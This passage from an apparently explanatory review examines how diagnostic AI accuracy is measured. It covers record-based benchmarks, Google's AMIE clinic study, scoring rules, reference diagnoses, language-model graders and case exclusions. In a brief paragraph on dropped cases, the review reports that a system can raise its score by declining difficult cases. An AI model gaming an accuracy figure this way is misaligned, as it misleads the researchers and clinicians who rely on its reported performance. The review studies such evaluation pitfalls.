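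In EDBench-CP, the system starts from this history and the triage record. It then orders examinations, blood tests and scans, each at a stated price, and writes its diagnosis in its own words. Wu and colleagues tested ten models with downloadable weights on 400 of the visits. The best, Qwen3.8-27B, was right in about half of them. In the 139 visits where the main diagnosis was a heart attack or another condition that can kill within hours, the models missed 24% to 45% of those diagnoses.

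These scores are far below the 82% to 88% that larger models reached on Schwethelm and colleagues' 10,000 cases. The cleaner histories are only one possible reason for the gap. Those models chose from 19 named diseases, whereas the main diagnoses in EDBench-CP have 3,389 labels. The 400 visits also included twice the usual share of life-threatening conditions. Running the same models on the original histories would show how much the rewriting affects the scores.

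Wu and colleagues did separate two other causes of failure. They gave each model only the opening information, then let it order tests, and finally gave it every result. For most models, ordering tests improved diagnosis between two fifths and four fifths as much as having every result did. In 45% of the cases a model got wrong when ordering tests, it was also wrong when given every result, so better ordering alone wouldn't have helped.

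Four emergency physicians from Hangzhou averaged 2.70 out of 5 on 307 of the visits, while Qwen3.8-27B averaged 3.41. This is weak evidence that the model is better, because the physicians worked from machine-translated records of American patients, in unfamiliar software, and each saw different cases.

The rewriting removes a sentence about a blood test, but it can't restore details the original author left out. The remaining symptoms are those a doctor selected after learning the diagnosis. Deleting diagnosis names did not narrow the gap in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. EDBench-CP includes only admitted patients, so it omits people with chest pain whom emergency doctors sent home.

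Schwethelm and colleagues limit what the system gets for each request. In MIMIC-CDM, a request for a physical examination returns the whole examination note, including findings the system didn't ask about. In their test, the system has to specify the part of the body, the laboratory test or the section of the patient's history. Their tables also separate examinations on admission from those at discharge, so a test maker can leave out the later ones.

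They used the new tables to rebuild the full records in MIMIC-CDM without the discharge examinations, and every model did as well as before or better. The examinations had evidently not been raising the scores, unless the tidier format made up for their loss. However, the history of the present illness still comes word for word from the discharge summary.

Even a perfectly timed record contains other people's diagnostic work. A system that orders the right scan in EDBench-CP may receive a report whose conclusion names a clot in the lung. In *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a small model had to distinguish two types of liver cancer in 181 patients' records. It was right in 92.3% of cases with the complete record, 86.2% with the radiologists' written conclusions hidden and 79.0% without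 any imaging. Nearly half of the benefit of the imaging came from the conclusions. Hospital doctors get the radiologist's conclusion too, so including it is realistic, but some of the credit for the model's accuracy belongs to the radiologist.

### Reading the history or asking for it

Bao and colleagues compared two systems. Decision2Care read the recorded history, while MIRA-v2, a later version of MIRA, had to question a simulated patient. The simulated patient's instructions restricted what it could reveal about events in the emergency department. No such restriction applied to the histories Decision2Care read, and 164 of the 546 described some of those events.

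Decision2Care read the history, but it wasn't consistently more accurate than MIRA-v2, which had to ask for it. Decision2Care was right in 86.5% of cases, while MIRA-v2 scored 86.1%, 89.9% and 91.7% with three different language models. These scores don't show how having to ask affects accuracy, because the systems also reason differently. Decision2Care assigns a probability to every option on a list without writing any text, and takes about two seconds per patient, compared with more than 90 for MIRA-v2. Measuring the effect of asking fairly would require testing the same system both ways.

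The descriptions of the emergency visit seem to have helped Decision2Care little. It scored 84.6% on the 437 admissions from the original MIRA-v2 test, after adjustment for the mix of diseases, and also 84.6% on the 321 whose histories didn't describe the visit. This fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that removing obvious giveaways changes little, though neither result rules out subtler help from the choice of symptoms.

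Bao and colleagues also compared Decision2Care's 84.6% with the 77.6% that four physicians scored on 290 admissions in the original MIRA study. The physicians had to question the simulated patient, and the two sets of admissions differed, so the 7-point gap does not directly measure a difference in skill.

When Bao and colleagues withheld the entire history but left everything else available, Decision2Care's accuracy fell from 86.5% to 59.4%. When the history was available, Decision2Care received it as text without asking any questions.

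## Studies with real patients in clinics

Decision2Care and the other systems tested on records received a history that a clinician had already taken. In a clinic, the system has to get the history from the patient before anyone knows the diagnosis. Few researchers have tested a diagnostic dialogue system this way. The most detailed study tested Google's AMIE at a primary care clinic in Boston. Brodeur and colleagues released it as a preprint in March 2026, and *The Lancet* published it in October, as Schaekermann (2026) announced in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*.

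### A chat before the appointment

The clinic has about 40,000 patients and belongs to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, the hospital whose records make up MIMIC-IV. The people in the study had booked urgent appointments, which here means prompt visits for new problems that aren't emergencies. They chatted with AMIE by text from home up to five days before their appointments.

AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model, without extra medical training. It was instructed to conduct the conversation in five phases. It asked for the main complaint, then chose further questions based on the diagnoses it was considering and the information it lacked. Next it tried to narrow down the possibilities and summarised what it had understood so that the patient could correct it. It presented possible diagnoses only after this, worded as topics to raise with the clinician, and finally answered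 the patient's remaining questions.

The clinician received the transcript and a summary, including the list of diagnoses. AMIE also wrote a plan for tests, treatment and follow-up, but the researchers kept it for later grading and did not show it to patients or clinicians.

AMIE had become slow because the research servers lacked computing power, so after 50 conversations the team switched it to Gemini 2.5 Flash, expecting little loss of quality. The study's results are therefore averages over two versions of the system, with about 49 patients each. With groups that small, even a fall from 96% to 86% between the versions could be due to chance.

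### From 1,452 visits to 98 patients

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Urgent appointments at the clinic during the study | 1,452 |
| Eligible patients who agreed by phone to take part | 140 |
| Patients who signed the consent form and began a chat | 114 |
| Patients who completed the chat | 100 |
| Patients who also attended the appointment | 98 |

The 98 patients correspond to about 7% of the appointments. Many of the other patients were not eligible, so 7% is not the share who agreed to take part. Participants had to be adults already registered at the clinic, with English as the primary language in their record and a single complaint that the triage staff had judged not to be an emergency. They also needed an account on the clinic's website and a laptop or desktop computer, since a physician would watch their screen during the chat.

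The researchers excluded pregnant patients because the hospital's ethics board required it, and people with mental health complaints because nobody had validated AMIE for them. The woman with the inflamed gallbladder might not have entered the study either, because a nurse who heard that she had been in constant pain for a day and had felt hot overnight could well have sent her to the emergency department.

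Recruitment was slower than expected, and halfway through the study the team raised the payment for a chat from $25 to $50. Of the 140 people who agreed by phone, 20 never completed the consent form and 6 didn't turn up for the chat.

These steps skewed the study toward younger patients. People over 60 made more than half of the clinic's urgent visits, but 51% of the participants were under 50. The shares of women and white patients were close to the clinic's. Slightly under half of the participants gave themselves the highest possible scores for skill with technology, and 37% used a chatbot several times a week.

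Selection distorts a score only if the system does better or worse with the people who are missing. Suppose AMIE's list contains the right diagnosis for 95% of patients under 60 and 80% of older ones, and a third of the participants are over 60. Its measured accuracy would be 90%, compared with 87% in a clinic where 55% of patients are over 60. These accuracies are invented, but they suggest that the age difference alone would change the result much only if accuracy differed greatly between the two age groups.

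The clinic study's language requirement may matter more, because AMIE did noticeably worse in Tu and colleagues' tests with simulated patients who had poor English. The clinic study mostly left such people out, so it can't show whether AMIE has the same problem with real patients. The supervising physicians also noticed that older patients often needed long chats, because they typed slowly and had many medicines and illnesses to discuss.

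People who join a study may also differ from other patients in ways that the study's tables don't show. A patient who volunteers to spend an hour talking to a chatbot before seeing a doctor is probably more willing than average to answer its questions.

### A physician on every call

One of seven physicians watched each chat live on a video call, where the patient shared their screen and the physician kept their camera and microphone off. The physician had to stop the chat if there was an immediate concern that someone would come to harm, if the AI was causing the patient serious distress, if its advice could do clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. Afterwards the physician talked to the patient and corrected any mistakes.

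No physician stopped a chat for any of these reasons. If 3% of chats like these warranted a stop, there would be no stops in 100 chats about 5% of the time, so the study can't rule out rates below about 3%. The patients also knew someone was watching, and Brodeur and colleagues suggest this may have kept them from confronting AMIE with things they had read online, which can make a language model's answers less safe.

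The preprint reports three cases in which a physician added to what a patient had heard. In the first, AMIE had placed a past operation in the future. In the second, the physician told the patient when to seek emergency care. In the third, the physician asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, which the patient turned out not to have. The third case is the most relevant to diagnosis, because the physician thought AMIE had left an important possibility open.

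The *Lancet* version has a higher count. According to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*, AMIE made something up in one chat, and physicians added clinical information in five. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) gives a total of up to six. A clinician rated one chat "somewhat harmful" because AMIE had frightened the patient by mentioning a possible cancer.

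Without the physicians, nobody would have corrected or completed those chats before the appointment. Hits Radio quotes the researchers' conclusion that the evidence "does not yet support autonomous use for diagnosis, triage, or management". Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of Britain's Royal College of GPs, similarly said that the study can't show how safe or effective AMIE would be without physician oversight.

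The study provides no evidence on how AMIE handles a real emergency, because triage staff had already removed the patients who needed emergency care and none of the participants later needed it. Brodeur and colleagues say this ability has not been studied in the real world.

### The final diagnosis was on 88 of 98 lists

Eight weeks after each appointment, three internists read the patient's chart, including later test results, scans and specialists' notes, and agreed on the most reasonable final diagnosis. They had not seen AMIE's output. Two of the three then read AMIE's chats and judged whether its list contained that diagnosis or something very close to it.

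AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the correct one for 88 of the 98 patients (90%), always within the first seven entries. The correct diagnosis was in the top three for 75% of patients and first for 56%. *Google AMIE Passes Peer Review With Limits* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the journal version keeps the 90% figure. With 98 patients, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 82% to 94%. Narrowing it to two points either side would take around 860 patients, or nearly six years of recruitment at this study's pace.

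Patients supplied their own history days before the appointment, and AMIE completed its list before the clinician saw them. Unlike in a record replay, nobody could have shaped the history to fit the answer.

AMIE's list came before the final diagnosis and may have influenced it, because the clinicians had been sent the list. If a clinician entered one of AMIE's suggestions in the chart as the diagnosis and the patient recovered without any tests, the internists might have accepted that suggestion as the final diagnosis. Hiding AMIE's output from the internists doesn't prevent this.

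Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study, and one of the two graders was a visiting researcher at Google for part of it. The 90% figure would be more convincing if the graders had no connection to the study, though these ties are not evidence that they graded generously.

The researchers also used Gemini 2.5 Pro to grade AMIE's list after every turn of each chat. In chats that ended with a correct list, accuracy was already much higher at the first turn than in the others, and it improved as the conversation went on. In the other chats, further questions didn't help. Brodeur and colleagues compare this lack of improvement to doctors settling on a diagnosis too early. Part of the difference may simply be that some complaints are easy to diagnose from the first sentence, while others stay unclear however many questions anyone asks.

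AMIE's confidence rose over the course of a chat whether or not its diagnoses were right. Clinicians therefore can't use that confidence to judge which of its diagnosis lists to distrust.

### The comparison with the clinic's own clinicians

The study measured this accuracy only for AMIE. To compare AMIE with the clinicians who saw the patients, the researchers asked eight internists to rate both sets of diagnoses and plans without being told which were AMIE's. Three internists rated each case. The clinicians were mostly physicians, some still in training, and about one in eight was a nurse practitioner.

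The raters found no significant difference in the quality of the lists (P = 0.6) or in whether the plans were appropriate (P = 0.1) or safe (P = 1.0). They rated the clinicians' plans as more practical (P = 0.003) and better value for money (P = 0.004). A study of 98 patients can easily miss a moderate difference, so the first three results don't establish that AMIE is as good as the clinicians.

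To hide whether AMIE or the clinician wrote each list, the researchers cut both lists in a pair to the length of the shorter one, usually the clinician's. This removed an advantage that AMIE's longer lists give it on its own accuracy measure. In 15 of its 88 correct lists, the final diagnosis was in fourth to seventh place, so it would have been cut if the clinician had named only three possibilities.

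The blinding was only partly successful. The raters guessed the source in 84% of cases and were right in 59% of all cases, so about 70% of their guesses were correct, well above the 50% expected from chance. Brodeur and colleagues present the 59% as a sign that the blinding worked, but it is a share of all cases, including those where the raters made no guess. Bias for or against AI could therefore have affected the raters' scores.

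The clinicians had more information than AMIE. They could examine the patient, hear how she spoke and read her medical record, and they had also been sent AMIE's transcript. In 44 of the 60 surveys they returned, clinicians said they had read the transcript or summary before the visit. In 57% of those 44, they thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did. The comparison is therefore between AMIE alone and clinicians who often had AMIE's help.

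It is unclear how much the transcript helped clinicians reach a diagnosis. They found it useful for preparing in 33 of the 44 cases, but this does not show that it made their diagnoses more accurate. Evidence from other settings is mixed. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes two earlier randomised studies of GPT-4. In the first, which used vignettes, access to the model did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning compared with their usual resources. In the second, physicians received information in stages, and the benefit was more modest than the model's own scores might suggest.

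The study understates AMIE's performance relative to unaided clinicians if the transcript improved the clinicians' lists, and overstates it if the transcript made them worse. The researchers could have measured the transcript's effect by withholding it from a random half of the clinicians. In *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) acknowledge that the study had no controlled comparison and plan larger studies that include one.

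AMIE also produced its list as part of its task, while the researchers extracted the clinicians' diagnoses from their charts. A busy clinician may consider five explanations but write down only the two she intends to act on. In the actor studies, by contrast, the physicians knew they had to write a list and how long it should be.

### Why the actor scores don't measure the gap

AMIE put the right diagnosis first for 91% of actors in the video study of August 2026 and for 56% of patients in the clinic. Almost everything else about the two studies differed too, so the 35-point difference doesn't measure how much using actors raises the system's accuracy.

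The clinic study tested a version of AMIE built on Gemini 2.5. The video study used a newer version, which might have done better in the clinic, and the first actor study, by Tu and colleagues, used an older one, so neither provides a clean comparison with the clinic study.

The clinic patients had different problems from those the actors portrayed. The actors' scenarios mostly described a recognisable disease, and they included only conditions that people can act. Some of the clinic patients had complaints that went away without anyone establishing the cause. One of the two patients who missed their appointments stayed away because the symptoms had already gone.

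In the clinic, AMIE took patients' histories by text before they saw a clinician. This was a narrower task than in the video study, where it ran the whole consultation and could ask the actor playing the patient to press on a sore knee or move an arm.

The two studies also defined the right answer differently. In the simulated cases, the scenario's writer decided what disease the patient had before the test began, while in the clinic, three internists inferred it from the patient's chart. When a cough clears up within a week, a chest infection and an irritated airway may both be reasonable diagnoses, but only one becomes the final diagnosis, and AMIE can lose a point for naming the other first.

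AMIE was more accurate than physicians in the actor studies, but in the clinic, raters saw no significant difference between its lists of possible diagnoses and the clinicians'. Brodeur and colleagues point out that the physicians in the first actor study had to type, whereas those in the clinic worked in their usual way. The clinic physicians also had the physical examination, the medical record and AMIE's transcript, any of which could have removed AMIE's advantage.

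Measuring the gap between AMIE's results with actors and with real patients would take a different experiment. Researchers could write scripts from the 98 patients' complaints and final diagnoses, have actors perform them with the same version of AMIE, and ask the same graders to score both sets of diagnosis lists. Any remaining difference in scores would come mainly from how people describe an illness they really have.

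### What the patients did that actors don't

In two chats, the patient wanted to talk about something other than the complaint in the appointment record. One turned out to have a pregnancy-related problem and the other a mental health problem, so the researchers had to exclude both. Finding out why a patient has come is part of the work in a clinic, but a vignette or an actor's script always starts from the right complaint.

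Of the 114 patients who began a chat with AMIE, 7 dropped out before reaching a diagnosis because of technical problems or departures from the study's rules, and 5 because the system failed. Others needed help with passwords, microphone permissions and screen sharing before they could start. AMIE produced a list that included the final diagnosis for 88 of the 114 patients, or 77%, counting those who dropped out.

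The 77% measures how often the whole arrangement worked, while the 90% measures how good AMIE's lists were. Researchers make a similar distinction in drug trials when they count patients who stopped taking the drug. As an estimate for an ordinary service, 77% is too low in one respect, because much of the trouble came from the supervision, and too high in another, because people without a computer could not take part.

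Real patients also rated AMIE's conversation lower than the actors had in the earlier studies, though their ratings were still mostly good. Fewer than half thought that it would keep their information confidential or that it seemed honest and trustworthy. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that this may reflect a basic limitation of simulated consultations.

The difference could affect accuracy as well as satisfaction. An actor can safely tell a chatbot about heavy drinking or a sexually transmitted infection because the facts come from a script, but a patient who doubts that the chat is private may leave such facts out. The study didn't measure how much its patients withheld, and they may have been more trusting than most, since they had agreed to take part.

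Physicians who read the transcripts rated AMIE higher than the patients did on all four questions that both groups answered, such as whether it showed empathy and understood the patient's concerns. They judged its questioning inadequate in only a few cases, most often on family history (4 of 98 chats). But like readers of simulated conversations, they couldn't see what a patient had left out.

### Other tests with patients

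Before AMIE, most of the evidence from real patients came from studies of symptom checkers. In the review by Wallace and colleagues, the checkers' top-1 accuracy was lowest among people with inflammatory arthritis and highest among people with low-priority complaints in an emergency department. Patient selection also affects these studies. Patients in a specialist clinic have usually seen another doctor first, so the clinic sees few people whose joint pain was a passing strain. A symptom checker's accuracy in that clinic is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy for everyone who enters "sore hands".

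Later studies of symptom checkers often measured outcomes other than diagnosis. Cotte and colleagues studied what patients intended to do, and what care they received, after using an AI symptom checker. According to Xi's (2026) summary for the medical news site 2 Minute Medicine, the checker reduced patients' uncertainty and led to more appropriate use of health services. These effects may matter more to a patient than the name of the disease, but a checker could have them even if it listed the wrong disease, as long as it judged the urgency correctly.

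Zeltzer and colleagues compared an AI system's recommendations with those of physicians in past virtual urgent care visits. The system combined several conventional machine-learning models with hand-written rules. Brodeur and colleagues summarize the study as showing that the system's diagnoses and plans could contribute meaningfully as part of the intake for such visits.

A retrospective study like this one still uses real complaints, and it is much easier to enlarge than the Boston study because nobody has to recruit patients or watch their chats. But comparing two sets of recommendations doesn't establish what was wrong with the patient. A video visit may end without any test, leaving reviewers to decide which recommendation seems better. The system also wasn't based on a language model, so its results are a poor guide to how AMIE or a current chatbot would perform in the same clinic.

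Language models have also talked to patients on health advice lines and before appointments with specialists. Alan Health, for example, required a physician to rate every reply from its chatbot, Mo, within 15 minutes. Studies of these uses mostly examined safety, satisfaction and efficiency, which can all be good even when the system's list of diagnoses is poor.

The closest counterpart to the Boston study is *Conversational Large Language Models for Vestibular Diagnosis in Outpatient Clinics*, from August 2026. A system running on the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 questioned 176 outpatients with vertigo or dizziness at five centres in China. Like AMIE, it had the patients' histories but no examination findings or test results.

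The design avoids two of the Boston study's problems. It doesn't depend on a single hospital, and patients used a tablet with a nurse's help, so they didn't need their own computer or much skill with one. But if the nurse explains a question or encourages a fuller answer, the measured accuracy depends partly on her help, and the system might be less accurate for a patient alone at home. The task is also narrower than AMIE's because the study covers only dizziness, so the main complaint is known before the first question.

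The same researchers gave 227 written histories of vertigo to ten language models and five senior ear, nose and throat specialists. Of these, 138 came from questionnaires that real patients had filled in, and experts had made up the other 89. Scoring the real and invented histories separately would show whether the models and doctors do better on the invented ones. Even then, a difference could come from the illnesses the experts chose to write about, unless the researchers compared histories with the same diagnosis.

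## How reference diagnoses and scoring rules change the figure

AMIE's accuracy in the Boston clinic was 56%, 75% or 90%, depending on how far down its list of diagnoses a match could be. All three figures come from the same lists for the same 98 patients. The figures also depend on the researchers' decisions about how close a match had to be, which diagnosis to treat as correct and which patients to leave out.

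### How far down the list to look

Brodeur and colleagues recorded where the final diagnosis appeared on each of AMIE's lists.

| Diagnoses counted | Patients with a match | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 55 of 98 | 56.1% | 46–66% |
| First two | 68 of 98 | 69.4% | 60–79% |
| First three | 73 of 98 | 74.5% | 66–83% |
| First five | 83 of 98 | 84.7% | 78–92% |
| First seven | 88 of 98 | 89.8% | 84–96% |

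The 95% interval shows how far the accuracy could be off because the study happened to include these patients and not others like them. If p is the accuracy and n the number of patients, the usual approximation, based on the normal distribution, is

95% interval = p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For the first diagnosis, p is 0.561 and n is 98. The standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), is 0.050. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives 0.098, so the 95% confidence interval extends about 10 percentage points either side of 56%.

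The approximation gets worse near 0% and 100%. If AMIE had found the diagnosis in all 98 patients, the formula would give an interval of zero width, which would wrongly imply that the system could never fail. The interval of 82% to 94% quoted earlier for AMIE's full lists comes from Wilson's method, which avoids this problem and here gives an interval about two points lower than the formula does.

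Accuracy was 56% when only the first diagnosis counted and 75% when any of the first three did. The rise comes entirely from the scoring rule, because the final diagnosis was in second or third place for 18 patients. The intervals for the two accuracies meet at 66%, but they only describe uncertainty about other patients, so this doesn't mean the accuracies might be equal.

A program can score well with a long list of diagnoses even if it knows little about the patient. Suppose seven diseases cause 80% of the coughs at a clinic, and the most common one causes 30%. A program that listed the same seven diseases for every coughing patient, with the most common first, would have a top-7 accuracy of 80% and a top-1 accuracy of 30% without asking any questions. AMIE's 90% would be easier to judge if we knew how a fixed list for each complaint would have scored on the same patients.

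Researchers often report top-10 accuracy even when the lists contain fewer than ten diagnoses. *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning*, the actor study with skin photos and heart tracings, reports it although neither AMIE nor the physicians always named ten. If a physician listed only four diagnoses, the top-10 score is based on those four.

### Exact and near matches

Two physicians separately graded AMIE's clinic lists on the five-grade Bond/Graber scale, then discussed the lists on which they disagreed.

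| Grade | What the list contains | AMIE's lists | Accuracy if this grade and higher count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | The actual diagnosis | 80 | 82% |
| 4 | Something very close, but not exact | 8 | 90% |
| 3 | Something closely related that might have helped | 8 | 98% |
| 2 | Something related that probably wouldn't have helped | 1 | 99% |
| 1 | Nothing close | 1 | 100% |

Brodeur and colleagues counted grades 4 and 5 as correct, which gives the 90%. Insisting on the exact diagnosis would lower it to 82%.

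The same choice affects top-1 accuracy. If all eight near matches were in first place, AMIE put the exact diagnosis first for only 47 patients, or 48%. From the same lists, a strict scorer could therefore report an accuracy as low as 48%, and a very lenient one 98%.

Accepting a near match makes sense if the difference wouldn't change what a doctor does next. Suppose a system listed gallstone pain, but not inflammation, for the woman with the inflamed gallbladder. One grader might give the list a 4, because either diagnosis would lead to the same ultrasound scan. Another might give it a 3, because inflammation can require antibiotics and an early operation.

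Graders can also judge a whole list instead of looking for one diagnosis. In the clinic study's blinded comparison, graders considered AMIE's list and the clinician's equally good for 67 patients. They preferred the clinician's for 18 and AMIE's for 13. When they judged each list separately, they rated 83% of AMIE's lists and 92% of the clinicians' favourably.

The P value of 0.6 for that comparison includes a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each P value by the number of questions asked, in this case five, because asking more questions makes it more likely that a difference will appear by chance. Without the correction, the P value for the lists would be about 0.12, which is still not significant but is weaker support for the idea that the lists were equally good. For the appropriateness of the treatment plans, the corrected P value is 0.1. Without the correction it would be about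 0.02, which many researchers would report as a significant advantage for the clinicians.

### Where the reference diagnosis comes from

Whoever writes a vignette decides what the patient has, so the reference diagnosis is correct by definition. Scoring against it can still be unfair if the written findings fit another disease equally well, as Johri and colleagues found with some of their skin cases.

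A panel of doctors can agree on a reference diagnosis for cases without an obvious answer, but the score then depends on the panel's instructions. The Oxford team accepted any condition that at least one of four doctors had listed, which made a match easier. In the HeartAgent study, experts named three diagnoses per case, and the system apparently lost credit for each one it missed.

Hospitals assign diagnosis codes to each stay, largely for billing and statistics. Researchers can use these codes to label thousands of cases with little effort, but a code may refer to a suspected or long-standing illness rather than the reason for the visit. Hager and colleagues therefore checked the discharge summary of every patient they found through codes.

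A scan, a culture or a tissue sample is usually stronger evidence than a clinician's judgement because it doesn't depend on how well anyone interpreted the patient's story. But tests can be wrong, and a study that requires one excludes patients whose doctors saw no need for it. For those patients, a clinician's judgement is often the only reference available.

A triage test can also use a guideline as its reference. In *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events*, three clinicians used Sweden's national triage guideline to decide how urgent each case was. The symptom checker's rules come from the same guideline, so the test largely measured how closely the software followed it.

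In two of the cases, the software's designers had deliberately departed from the guideline. Under the guideline, a doctor should see a child within a few hours if the child is very thirsty or urinates a lot, since these can be signs of diabetes. The software allows 24 hours if the child has none of seven other symptoms, such as vomiting or confusion. All 14 runs of these two cases counted as errors. If the reference had allowed 24 hours, the software's accuracy would have been 95% instead of 91%. The score can't show whether the guideline or the designers were right.

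### Diagnoses with and without a test

For the AMIE study, a physician reviewed the charts after the study and noted how each patient's final diagnosis had come about. The published totals imply this breakdown:

| Basis of the final diagnosis | Patients |
|---|---|
| A diagnostic test, without a specialist | 32 |
| A diagnostic test and a specialist | 14 |
| A specialist, without a test | 17 |
| The primary care clinician alone, without a test | 35 |

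Tests confirmed 46 diagnoses, and the other 52 were presumptive. Brodeur and colleagues plot AMIE's accuracy for both groups and describe it as high for the confirmed diagnoses and somewhat higher for the presumptive ones. They found no significant difference between the groups.

The overall counts limit what the two accuracies can be. AMIE's full lists contained the final diagnosis for 88 patients. At most 52 of them had presumptive diagnoses, so at least 36 were among the 46 with test-confirmed diagnoses. If accuracy was higher in the presumptive group, the lists can have included the diagnosis for at most 41 of those 46. Accuracy would then be between 78% and 89% for test-confirmed diagnoses and between 90% and 100% for presumptive ones. The gap was probably smaller than 78% versus 100%, because a gap that large would have been statistically significant.

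The study was too small to detect a modest difference. If the true accuracies were 87% and 92%, researchers would need almost 600 patients in each group for an 80% chance of finding the difference.

Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam also report that accuracy tended to be higher when the reference was the primary care clinician's presumptive diagnosis. This could be because of the information AMIE had. A clinician who diagnoses a cold from the patient's history uses much the same information as AMIE, but a diagnosis that takes a blood test and two more visits depends on facts that a chat could not have supplied. The clinicians had also received AMIE's list of possible diagnoses, which could have influenced their own and so raised the measured accuracy.

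Agreement with a doctor doesn't prove that a system is right, even if neither has influenced the other. Suppose a doctor correctly diagnoses 80 of 100 patients, and a system names the same disease as the doctor in 90 of the 100 cases. If the ten disagreements all concern patients whom the doctor diagnosed correctly, the system is right in 70 cases. If they all concern patients whom the doctor misdiagnosed, and the system is right each time, it is right in 90.

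Recovery doesn't settle the question either, because most sore throats get better whatever the doctor calls them.

### When a language model does the grading

Tests with thousands of conversations usually use a language model to grade the diagnoses. *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* reports that the grader in the first AMIE actor study, Med-PaLM 2, a Google model adapted to medicine, agreed only moderately with specialists. The grader in CRAFT-MD agreed with medical experts in 93.35% of its judgements.

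How much the errors change a score depends on their direction. If m is the share of correct diagnoses that the grader rejects, and f the share of wrong ones that it accepts, then

measured accuracy = true accuracy × (1 − m) + (1 − true accuracy) × f

If m and f were both 6.65%, the rate of agreement would be the same as in CRAFT-MD. A system that is right 90% of the time would then score 85%, and one that is right 10% of the time would score 15%. Equal error rates therefore make good and bad systems look more alike. A grader that errs only by accepting wrong diagnoses raises every score, especially those of the weakest systems.

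A single rate of agreement doesn't distinguish these graders, and it can be high even for a useless one. A grader that approved all of AMIE's clinic lists without reading them would have agreed with the physicians on 88 of 98, or 90%. Researchers should therefore report separately how often a grader approves lists that physicians reject and how often it rejects lists that they approve.

Longer lists give a lenient grader more chances to accept a wrong diagnosis. Suppose the grader has a 1% chance of accepting each wrong diagnosis, independent of the others. If the correct diagnosis is missing, the grader will find a false match on about 3% of lists with three entries and 10% of lists with ten.

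Language models can also alter the answers before anyone grades them. In the clinic study's blinded comparison, the researchers used one to reword AMIE's and the clinicians' output so that raters couldn't recognise the style. They checked 30 reworded outputs from each side and found three clinically significant changes, all in AMIE's. Raters may therefore have judged AMIE on a few statements that weren't in its original output.

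### Cases that drop out of the count

A system can improve its score by declining difficult cases. In Kesmen and colleagues' test with a distrustful simulated patient, GPT-5.4-nano was right in 89% of the cases it answered, but in only 32% of all cases.

When scoring each symptom checker, Schmieding and colleagues left out any vignette it could not triage. The typical checker gave advice on 40 of the 45 vignettes. If it was right about 24 of those 40, its accuracy would be 60%, but counting the five missing vignettes as failures would reduce this to 53%. Leaving vignettes out avoids penalising checkers made only for adults or only for children for cases they were never meant to handle, but it also means that two checkers' scores may cover different patients.

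In the Swedish triage study, excluding some runs lowered the published accuracy figure. Seven physicians each entered 69 cases into the symptom checker, making 483 runs. The researchers excluded 35 runs because five of the cases were too vague to have one right answer, and another 58 because the physician had added or omitted symptoms. Accuracy was 91% on the remaining 390 runs and 93% on all 483.

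The researchers used two standards to reach the 93%, however. They judged the excluded runs by the symptoms that the physicians had entered, and found the checker's advice appropriate every time. If all 93 excluded runs counted as failures, accuracy would be 74%. That is too harsh, since the software can't account for symptoms that nobody entered, but it shows how much the exclusions affect the figure.

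The researchers also examined wrong results more closely than right ones. When the checker's advice differed from the reference, they reviewed every answer to see whether the physician had entered the case incorrectly. When the advice matched, they only checked that it was reasonable for the case. This made apparent errors easier to remove from the count than apparent successes.

Brodeur and colleagues reported how many clinic patients left at each stage. Without those counts, readers couldn't calculate AMIE's 77% accuracy among all the patients who began a chat.

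### What reporting guidelines ask for

Brodeur and colleagues followed TRIPOD-LLM, a reporting guideline for medical studies of language models. Under this guideline, researchers should identify the model and its version, describe the prompts, and say how recent the training data is. If people assess the output, researchers should also report the assessors' qualifications, the instructions they received, and how well they agreed with each other.

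STARD-AI is a guideline for studies of diagnostic accuracy. It extends an older guideline, STARD, under which researchers should define the reference standard, explain why they chose it, and say whether the people who applied it knew the test's results. Researchers should also account for every participant, explain how they handled missing or unclear results, and give confidence intervals. STARD-AI adds items specific to AI, such as where the data came from and how researchers divided it between training and testing.

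These guidelines make a study easier to judge, but they don't guarantee that everything is public. The AMIE paper, for example, includes the prompts for rewording the diagnoses but not the prompts that ran AMIE, which its developers withheld mainly for safety reasons. The guidelines also don't set a list length or a minimum Bond/Graber grade, so two studies that follow them can still measure accuracy differently.

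Before comparing two accuracy figures, a reader needs to know:

- how many diagnoses counted, and how many each list actually contained
- whether near matches counted, and who or what graded them
- who set the reference diagnoses, what share of them a test confirmed, and whether the system's answers could have influenced them
- how many cases began the test, how many dropped out, and why
- whether the system chose from a list of answers or named the disease unaided
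- how many different cases there were, and how wide the confidence interval is
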